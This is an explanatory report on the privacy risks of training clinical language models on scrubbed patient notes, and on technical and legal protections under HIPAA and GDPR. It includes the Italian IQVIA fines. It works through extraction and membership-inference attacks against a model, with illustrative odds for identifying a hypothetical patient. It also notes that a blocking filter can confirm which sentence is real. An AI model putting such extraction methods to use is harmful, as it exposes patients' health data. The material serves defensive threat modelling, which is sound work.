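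Later training can also remove the protection a model gains from being trained on de-identified records. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez propose training a model on protected records, then briefly on the originals to recover its accuracy. They state that the resulting model has no protection, and their scheme relies on returning to the earlier version when a patient asks to be forgotten. A hospital does the same thing, possibly without noticing, when it buys a model trained on scrubbed notes and fine-tunes it on its own identified notes. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a doctor accepts a suggested line in a discharge note, and the line contains another patient's name and telephone number from the fine-tuning data.

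### Why k-anonymous places and ages do not prevent memorisation

In the nine-row table of women from western Massachusetts, Calder shared the published values "013" and "1960s" with two other women. Suppose the hospital puts each woman's coarse values at the top of her note and trains a model on the notes.

The coarse values appear in many notes, so training adjusts the model much less for them than for surprising words such as "sarcoidosis" and "Anchorage". Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues note that the usual methods of reaching k-anonymity leave confidential details like diagnoses unchanged. The model therefore trains on all of the distinctive text, with the same coarse header before three quite different stories.

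The header does become less useful to an attacker. Someone who supplies only "013, 1960s" could get any of the three women's stories, a blend of them, or more likely something typical of the whole collection. In that sense k-anonymity still works in a model, and the weak results for demographic prompts are consistent with this. It stops working as soon as the attacker adds a detail from the narrative. "School bus" fits only one of the three notes, so the other two women in the group no longer hide her. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez would let the holder count every attribute as a quasi-identifier, which makes the data less useful, but in free text that would mean counting nearly every word.

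*k* does not predict how much a model will memorise about a patient. A woman with a *k* of 1, whose place and birth year nobody shares, may have a single note about a sore throat, in the same words as ten thousand others, and a model will retain almost nothing about her. A woman with a *k* of 50 may have had an unusual disease for ten years, with the same paragraph copied into every note. That paragraph is among those in the collection that a model is most likely to memorise.

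A higher *k* can even accompany a higher risk of memorisation. If a hospital counts notes when it should count patients, thirty notes about Calder will satisfy *k* = 30 even though she is the only patient in the group. Repeating her history across thirty notes would also make the model more likely to memorise it.

### How sure an attacker has to be

Domingo-Ferrer sets a strict standard for a successful attack. In his example, Alice runs a membership test on records that match what she knows about her neighbour Neil, and concludes that one of them was in the training data. Unless the training data cover the whole population, that record might belong to someone else with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data do cover everyone, Alice learns nothing from finding him there. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*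 (2026) makes the same argument.

This is Barth-Jones's objection to the Weld match, applied to a model, and it has the same weakness. Alice may know from other sources that Neil was a patient. She may also have details that fit nobody else, in which case it doesn't matter who is missing from the training data. "Unequivocal", the word both works use, is also a stricter standard than most harms require. An employer who is 70% sure that an applicant has HIV may act on that belief without being certain. It makes more sense to ask how probable a correct identification is.

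### The chances of naming Ruth Calder

For an attacker to learn something about Calder from the hospital's model, four things have to happen. The model must emit the relevant text, and the attacker must recognise it as real. The details in it must fit nobody else in the population, and a source that gives her name must contain the same details. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the overall chance is their product:

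> P(named) = P(emitted) × P(recognised) × P(unique) × P(in auxiliary data)

The uniqueness term is the one that geography affects directly. Suppose one woman of her age in 300 drives a school bus, and one such driver in 2,000 is hurt in a crash on ice in a given year. Both rates are invented. About one woman of her age in 600,000 would then fit. With the same even spread of ages as before, the formula for the unique share gives:

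| Place in the output | Women of her birth year | Chance that nobody else fits |
|---|---|---|
| Area 013 | 535 | 99.9% |
| A state of seven million people | 45,000 | 93% |
| The United States, 340 million people | 2.2 million | 3% |

Going from a three-digit area to a whole state hardly protects her, because the crash is so unusual. Losing the location completely protects her much more.

The remaining probabilities are guesses, and all of the next table is illustrative. It compares a stranger who has the scrubbed file, a stranger who can use only the model, and a neighbour who knows about the crash and can use only the model. The second stranger generates 1,000 notes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of containing Calder's story. The neighbour already knows Calder's name and can describe the crash in the prompt.

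| Step (illustrative) | Stranger, file | Stranger, model | Neighbour, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her text comes out | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| The attacker recognises it as real | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Nobody else fits, given 013 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| A named source has the same details | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| All four | 0.30 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |

On these numbers, the stranger's chance of identifying the patient is about one in three with the file and one in 33,000 with the model. The neighbour's chance would be close to certainty with the file and is one in 40 with the model. Most of the difference comes from the first two steps, which have no counterpart in a table. Coarsening 013 to the state would multiply each total by 0.93, so for a patient with a story like hers, it matters much less than whether the model emits the story.

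A model can also lose the place by accident. The ZIP code in a file stays attached to its row, but a model might output the story of the crash without its header, or with a header from another patient's note. The stranger would then search the wrong newspapers or, with no place given, have to consider the whole country, which lowers the chance to about one in 1.3 million.

Generating a hundred times as many notes would raise the chance that Calder's story is among them from 0.001 to about 0.1, but the stranger would then have 100,000 plausible notes to sort through and no file to compare them with. The neighbour's chance is more uncertain than the stranger's. Ronaghi's model revealed HIV for about a third of the patients who had it, when the attacker had appointment details and the notes still had names. The figure of 0.05 for a scrubbed note and a prompt about a bus crash could be several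 times too high or too low, and repeated copying of Calder's diagnosis would increase it.

These odds are also for one patient and one attacker. Suppose 2,000 patients in the training data had accidents as newsworthy as Calder's. A stranger who generated 1,000 notes could expect to identify 0.06 of these patients. A thousand strangers who each generated 1,000 notes could expect about 60 correct identifications in total, including some repeats. They would also match an unknown number of people to the wrong record.

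## Technical and legal protections

An attacker can identify Ruth Calder through a hospital's model only if the model outputs text from her record, the attacker recognises that text as real, the details fit nobody else, and they match a source that names her, such as a newspaper story. The hospital can make each of these steps harder, although it can't withdraw the newspaper story.

| Measure | Step it makes harder | Main cost |
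|---|---|---|
| Coarser places and dates | Showing that nobody else fits | Researchers can't compare districts or seasons |
| Better scrubbing | Matching the text to a named source | Lost clinical words |
| Realistic replacement names | Recognising a real identifier | Notes about invented people with real people's names |
| Removing repeated text | Getting the text out | Notes that no longer make sense alone |
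| Differentially private training | Getting the text out | Rare facts, and sometimes overall quality |
| Limits on access | Getting the text out by many attempts | Fewer outside users and testers |
| Leakage tests | None directly, but they reveal failures | Extra training runs and expert time |

### Coarser details and replacement names

Coarsening geography mainly protects patients whose records contain nothing unusual. Replacing the ZIP code prefix 013 with the whole state does little to hide a bus driver who crashed on ice, but it gives ample protection to someone whose note mentions only asthma.

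Coarser dates also make it harder to extract text from a model, because a model that never saw exact birth or visit dates can't respond to them as Ronaghi's did. Keeping only the year hides the intervals between events, so Stanford instead shifts all of a patient's dates in its SHIELD notes by the same number of days. Someone who knows one true date can undo the shift. If the newspaper dates Calder's crash to 9 February and her note dates it to 20 March, the shift is 39 days, and subtracting 39 days from every other date in her notes gives the true dates.

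Better scrubbing removes details that directly identify a patient. Running several detectors together now catches nearly all patients' names in some kinds of letter, though it also alters about one ordinary word in eight. How much scrubbing protects a trained model is less clear. In Boutet's experiment, removing direct identifiers did little to weaken a membership test that relied on other unusual words.

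Replacing names with realistic invented ones, rather than placeholders, makes any real name the scrubber misses harder to recognise. If the scrubber replaces 95% of the names, about one name in twenty in the training text is still real, and nothing in the model's output shows which. The drawback is that some invented names will belong to real people, and a reader who takes the output for fact could believe that someone who was never a patient has a disease.

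### Removing repeated text

If 30 of Calder's notes repeat the same sentence, keeping only one copy means the model trains on it a thirtieth as often. Few other measures reduce exposure so much for so little effort, and patients with long, heavily copied records benefit most.

A program that looks for identical runs of words will catch pasted text but miss a diagnosis that several doctors describe in their own words. This gap is serious because rewording seems to help a model store a fact. Deleting the copied history also leaves follow-up notes that refer to illnesses they no longer mention, and a model trained on them may learn to write incomplete notes. A hospital could avoid this by keeping notes whole and using only one or two per patient, but the training data would then omit the course of long illnesses.

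Deleting template wording that appears in thousands of patients' records protects privacy much less. It mainly makes leakage tests easier to interpret, because fewer matches will be stock phrases.

Tonekaboni and colleagues also suggest, in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, considering the order of the training text, since models tend to retain early examples less than late ones. A hospital could train on its most sensitive notes first. Ordering alone is probably a weak protection, though, because the Yale team found that most of the guideline text one medical model had memorised survived further training. Tonekaboni and colleagues also warn that a larger or more varied collection is not a safeguard in itself, because models trained on very large mixed collections still memorise text.

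None of this has been tested directly on clinical data. The evidence that repetition drives memorisation comes mostly from web text and invented biographies. No one seems to have run the obvious experiment yet, which is to train the same model on a hospital's notes with and without the copied passages.

### Differential privacy and epsilon

Scrubbing and deduplication depend on someone spotting the risky text. Differential privacy instead limits the influence of every record, whatever it contains.

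Let *D* and *D*′ be two training collections that differ by one record, such as Calder's note. Let *A* be a training program that makes some random choices, and *S* any set of models it might produce. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

> Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

The condition holds in both directions, since either collection may be the one with the extra note. When ε (epsilon) is small, the hospital is almost equally likely to end up with any given model whether or not it included Calder's note, so nobody can use the model to learn much that depends on her note.

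The value of ε limits how far an attacker's beliefs can move. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance, or a 1% chance, that her note was in the training data. After the best possible attack on the model, the probability can rise no higher than this:

| ε | Factor e^ε | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

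At ε = 8, differential privacy guarantees very little, because its bound still allows an attacker to become nearly certain that a particular record was in the training data. Real attacks usually fall well short of such bounds, which is why developers often accept values of ε with weak formal guarantees.

The usual method of differentially private training, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits how much each example can adjust the model's parameters. It then adds random noise to the total adjustment before applying it. A surprising word like "sarcoidosis" therefore can't cause an unusually large adjustment, and the noise obscures the adjustment it does cause. The model can still learn wording that thousands of notes share, because their adjustments add up.

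This method needs a small allowance, δ (delta), added to the right-hand side of the inequality. δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a program that published one randomly chosen note in full would satisfy the inequality, even with ε = 0.

Differential privacy unavoidably limits what a model can learn about medicine, because a program whose result barely depends on any one patient can't learn something that only one patient's record contains, even if it is the most interesting case in the hospital. Differential privacy also doesn't stop attribute inference. If the model learns from many other patients' notes that a certain combination of drugs usually means HIV, it can apply that pattern to Calder whether or not it trained on her record.

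### A test on synthetic clinical notes

A hospital might use such a model to write artificial notes and share them in place of real ones. Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, tested this with three models and 1,304 notes from a public collection. The collection's compilers had already replaced the real identifiers with realistic invented ones, so the leaks in this test exposed no real patients.

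The team fine-tuned each model with differential privacy at ε = 1, 4 and 8, and without it. To generate a synthetic note, they extracted key phrases from a real note, removed any identifiers they recognised, and asked the model to write a note using what remained. They counted a leak when the synthetic note contained an identifier from the real note. The table gives results for two of the models with the shorter prompts. The leak counts are averages over three runs.

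| Model | ε | Notes affected, of 1,304 | Key phrases used | Similarity to the real note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 15 | 5.3% | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4 | 20 | 5.9% | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8 | 28 | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 Large | No limit | 49 | 24.1% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 27 | 21.9% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 32 | 20.1% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 30 | 21.3% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No limit | 29 | 19.2% | 0.62 |

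For GPT-2, the strictest differential privacy setting cut leaks by about two-thirds but severely degraded the notes, which used only a fifth as many of the requested phrases. For Llama 3.1, differential privacy barely reduced quality and made no clear difference to leaks. Llama 2 7B leaked less than either model at every setting, with affected notes rising from 13 at ε = 1 to 25 without a limit. It used slightly more of the requested phrases with differential privacy than without. The quality scores compare wording and meaning. Sarkar and colleagues did not test whether a doctor or a medical program could use the notes.

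The study concludes that differentially private tuning alone does not prevent identifiers from reappearing. That is right as a practical warning, but the leak counts are hard to interpret because the study gives no figures for untuned models. In one example, the real patient worked at Alaska Air. The prompt included the phrase "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines". A model that had never seen the note could easily have done the same, so some of the 27 affected notes at ε = 1 may contain correct guesses rather than leaks.

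The differential privacy guarantee also doesn't cover the prompts. It limited what the models learned in training, but each synthetic note depended on phrases taken directly from a real one. When the team left identifiers in those phrases, the number of affected notes for Llama 3.1 at ε = 1 rose from 27 to 293. A hospital that wanted the guarantee to cover the notes it shared would have to write prompts without consulting individual records.

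Tests of longer passages are more encouraging. Sarkar and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Yue and colleagues planted invented private phrases in restaurant and business reviews. A GPT-2 model tuned at ε = 4 reproduced none of them, even after 100 repetitions, while an ordinary model reproduced four out of five. Sarkar and colleagues also report that VaultGemma, a model trained with differential privacy on sequences of 1,024 tokens, showed no detectable memorisation when testers gave it 50 tokens of a training document and looked for the next 50. These tests are closer to measuring what differential privacy is defined to do, which is to hide the influence of a whole record. A single word, such as an employer's name, may occur in many records, and the model may also have learned it in earlier training.

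### Why the guarantee must cover a patient

The definition depends on what counts as one record. Sarkar and colleagues counted each note as a record, which is convenient for training but leaves a patient with several notes much less protected.

Suppose Calder has *m* notes. Removing them one at a time changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε each time, so removing all of them can change it by

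> e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(*m*ε).

The patients in Ronaghi's collection had 14 notes on average. If ε = 1 for each note, a patient with 14 notes has ε = 14, a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million. The allowance δ grows even faster. For a patient with *m* notes, the standard formula gives *m*e^((*m*−1)ε)δ. With δ at one in 1,304, as in the synthetic-note study, the result exceeds 1 for anyone with seven or more notes, and the formula guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

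The remedy is to count all of a patient's notes as one record. The training program combines the adjustments from Calder's notes before it applies the size limit, so that 30 notes have no more influence than one. This makes it harder to train a useful model. Ronaghi's collection had 14 times as many notes as patients, so the noise would have to mask each person's influence among one-fourteenth as many records. Removing copied text and limiting the number of notes per patient would reduce the loss of usefulness.

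The program must know which notes, and which sequences split from long notes, belong to the same patient. Matching them inside the hospital is safest, because a file that keeps a permanent code for each patient is easier to link.

Even this doesn't cover everything about Calder. Her sister's record may mention a sibling with sarcoidosis who drives a school bus, and that sentence counts towards the sister's limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover a news story about Calder in the web text the model was trained on earlier.

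### Limits on access and queries

Limits on access work best against strangers who have to try many times. Hayes and colleagues calculated that extracting their most easily extracted passage would take about 230,000 attempts. At 100 requests a day, that would take more than six years from one account, or 23 days from a hundred accounts. An attacker who has downloaded the model's parameters is limited only by computing power. A neighbour who can describe Calder's crash may need only a few prompts, which a daily limit would not prevent.

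A service can also return only text and withhold the model's probabilities, which many membership attacks usually rely on. An attacker can still estimate some of these probabilities by sampling repeatedly.

Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend restricted access, rate limits, logging, and monitoring for users who appear to be extracting text. They treat output filters and training a model to refuse as secondary measures, because the memorised text stays in the model's parameters and persistent users may find a way around them. A filter that blocks only sentences matching the training notes can even help an attacker. For example, a neighbour of the patient can suggest possible sentences and learn from a block which one was real.

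Access limits need continual enforcement, whereas differential privacy's guarantee holds however many questions people ask. Access limits can also reduce privacy for patients elsewhere, because a small hospital that can't download a model must send its own patients' details to whoever runs it. But they let an operator shut down a hosted model when someone finds a leak, which isn't possible once others have copied the model's parameters.

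### Leakage tests before release

A hospital testing its own model has an advantage over an attacker because it has the clinical notes. It can check whether an output is real and compare patients inside and outside the training data. Tonekaboni and colleagues list tests including membership inference, targeted extraction and structured attempts by experts to provoke unwanted outputs. They also suggest "canaries", invented records that the developer plants in the training data and later tries to recover. Because the developer controls how often each canary appears, this can show how many times a record can be repeated before the model reproduces it.

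The choice of prompts matters as much as the number. Tonekaboni and colleagues grade leaks by what the attacker must already know, which is a sensible way to plan a test but not always easy to apply. One of their examples is a request for a triage note about a woman in her thirties, seen at a named hospital in March 2024 with certain findings. They class it as requiring no patient-specific information, but anyone who knew which findings to mention might well have a particular woman in mind. A useful test of Calder's note would try a generic prompt, a prompt using the facts in the newspaper, and a prompt using the facts a relative knows, and report the results separately.

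If a hospital tests 1,000 randomly chosen patients and finds no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence, or 3,000 people in a million. The hospital should therefore test more heavily among the patients whose records it expects are more likely to leak, such as those with rare diseases, newsworthy accidents or records that have been copied many times.

Testing protects patients only if someone acts on a bad result. Developers can restrict access, retrain the model or try to remove specific text from it, but Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the field still lacks clear criteria for when a leak requires action. They recommend continuing the tests after release because both the model and the way people use it may change.

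### The status of a model under HIPAA

A hospital that relies on Safe Harbor must remove the listed identifiers and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Suppose the hospital tests a model trained on its records and finds that a prompt mentioning a school bus and ice makes the model describe Calder's accident and reveal her sarcoidosis. According to Tonekaboni and colleagues, evidence that a model reproduces patient information or helps people link records could call the hospital's compliance into question, but how the requirement applies to leaks through a model remains legally uncertain.

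Part of the uncertainty is about what the hospital has to know. Rijo (2026) says in *Explaining de-identification* that a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare condition fails the legal test even after removing every listed identifier. HHS reads the knowledge requirement more narrowly and does not count published studies. On that reading, a hospital that has only read Ronaghi's paper has no actual knowledge about its own model, but one that has run Ronaghi's test on its model may have such knowledge. The requirement could therefore discourage hospitals from running the tests that patients need most.

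It is also unclear what a late discovery changes legally. The hospital may have released the notes years before anyone found the leak, when it had no reason to doubt they were safe. The leak might affect the legal status of the old file, of any further release of it, or only of the model.

Expert determination is better suited to a model because the expert can consider the planned release, its likely users and the results of leakage tests together. An assessment of the training file alone does not cover the model's release, since far more people may be able to use the model than the file.

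HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and certain other health organisations, along with the contractors that handle health information for them. It does not automatically apply to a software company that receives de-identified notes and trains a model on them. By contrast, Rijo explains that California's consumer privacy law requires a business that relies on de-identification of commercial data to promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and to bind every recipient by contract to the same conditions. A hospital could ask for similar promises from people who receive its model, but they would be hard to enforce against anonymous users of a public web page.

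### The status of a model under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data. Data are personal if anyone could identify a person from them by means reasonably likely to be used, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. Unlike Safe Harbor, the GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove. Replacing names with codes makes data pseudonymous, but the regulation generally still applies.

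Since 2014, European regulators have used three tests to assess whether data is anonymous: whether someone can single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer new information about them. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, considered when AI models are anonymous and concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically so. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant.

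A model therefore doesn't automatically have the same status as its training data. A model trained on named patients could be anonymous if its developer can show that it won't reveal the patients' data. A model trained on truly anonymous notes should be anonymous with respect to those notes, since training can't restore identifying information that the notes lack. But if the hospital wrongly labeled the notes anonymous, that label doesn't make the model anonymous.

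Under the opinion, developers should document their precautions and tests, and regulators should judge each case. It sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". When prompted with appointment details, Ronaghi's model disclosed about a third of the HIV infections among the patients tested, so it would be very hard to defend as anonymous. A model with a strict patient-level guarantee and clean test results would be much easier to defend. Most models trained on scrubbed notes fall somewhere between these two, and there is little evidence to show where. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle the matter because, as Tonekaboni and colleagues point out, it sets no privacy thresholds for memorisation or membership inference.

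Later developments have put more weight on who holds the data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. According to *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026), Italy's regulator reads the ruling to mean that coded data need not be personal data for a recipient who cannot re-identify anyone. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, take a similar position. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) summarises them as meaning that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people.

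For a model, this could mean that the parameters are personal data for the hospital, which can compare outputs with its notes, but anonymous for a distant company without access to those notes. The distinction is much less useful for a public release, because the users then include Calder's neighbours, her employer and anyone willing to search the local news. A developer can hardly claim that none of them has reasonable means to identify her.

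European regulators have also begun to address the public text that clinical records can be matched against. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft, advise private developers to filter out categories of personal data, avoid some kinds of website altogether and consider synthetic text. A developer who followed this advice closely might leave the crash report that names Calder out of the training data, but a model with web search could still find it.

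### Italy's decision on IQVIA

A recent Italian case shows how a regulator applies these tests to coded health records. On 23 September 2026 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined IQVIA Solutions Italy, part of a multinational health data company, €7 million over a database about roughly one million patients of 800 family doctors (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026*, 2026). IQVIA used the database for studies, including some for drug companies. The EDPB published an official summary of the decision, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026).

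*Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) reports that IQVIA commissioned an add-on to doctors' practice software that extracted patient records and sent them on, and that it paid for the doctors' subscriptions to the practice software. One table listed every medicine prescribed to every enrolled patient. IQVIA regarded the resulting data as anonymous.

The Garante disagreed, mainly because each patient kept the same code over time. The code let a reader follow one person through years of diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations and vaccinations, alongside birth year, sex and location data. According to the EDPB summary, this combination could be used to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means. Safe Harbor permits birth year, sex and diagnoses, so a US hospital's de-identified file might not count as anonymous in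 Italy.

In its defense, IQVIA pointed out that it had hashed each code, using a one-way scrambling process to turn it into a meaningless string, and that an assessment based on k-anonymity had given a final risk value of 3, which it called low. According to Hennis, the Garante answered that hashing makes an identifier unreadable but leaves the record just as distinctive, and that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes, so a risk of singling someone out can remain. The Garante also held that the ability to re-identify was enough, whether or not IQVIA intended to use it. These objections are sound, because diagnosis codes alone distinguished more than 96% of study patients at Vanderbilt, and a permanent patient code links a patient's diagnoses into such a list.

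The protections failed more clearly in the free-text fields, where doctors had typed identifying details that the add-on did not remove. IQVIA had not checked what it extracted. The database contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, with health information for about 3,080 of them. imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026) reports that the identifiers included names, tax codes, addresses and contact details, and that the data went back as far as 2001. These were about one in 300 patients, and coarsening their birth dates or locations could not have protected them.

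IQVIA also argued that it was only a technical and financial partner in a project led by the doctors' professional society. The Garante held it responsible from the moment of collection, because it had chosen the add-on, owned the database and used it for its own business. For the same reason, IQVIA could not rely on the SRB ruling as a mere recipient of coded data. A hospital or company that removes identifiers from notes and then trains a model on them might face the same objection.

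Because the data were personal, the GDPR's ordinary duties applied, and the EDPB summary lists several that IQVIA had not met. It lacked a valid legal ground for using the records and had not told patients enough about this use. It had set no limit on how long it would keep the data, had not formally assessed the risks, and had protected the database poorly. To continue, IQVIA must comply within 120 days, or the doctors must anonymise the records themselves under safeguards the authority specifies. The company has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

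The Garante had made a similar ruling in 2023 against a company called THIN, which replaced patient identifiers with random codes, hashed the codes, kept only the year of birth and grouped heights and weights into wide bands. Mondaq's *Did I really anonymize that data* reports that an outside firm then tried to re-identify people so that THIN could discard risky data. The Garante still found the process flawed because it left each patient distinguishable from the others. In France, the regulator CNIL fined another IQVIA subsidiary €5 million in May 2026 over two warehouses of coded health data, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies, according to ActuIA's *The CNIL Fines IQVIA €5 Million* (2026).

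These cases concerned databases, but they also matter to developers who train models on similar records. Opinion 28/2024 also considers models whose developers used personal data unlawfully. If such a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the earlier unlawful use of data does not make that operation unlawful. If the model is not anonymous, regulators may take the earlier unlawful use into account when they judge how people use the model. A developer who believed the training file was anonymous might have no leakage tests to show regulators, and would have to start testing a model already in use.
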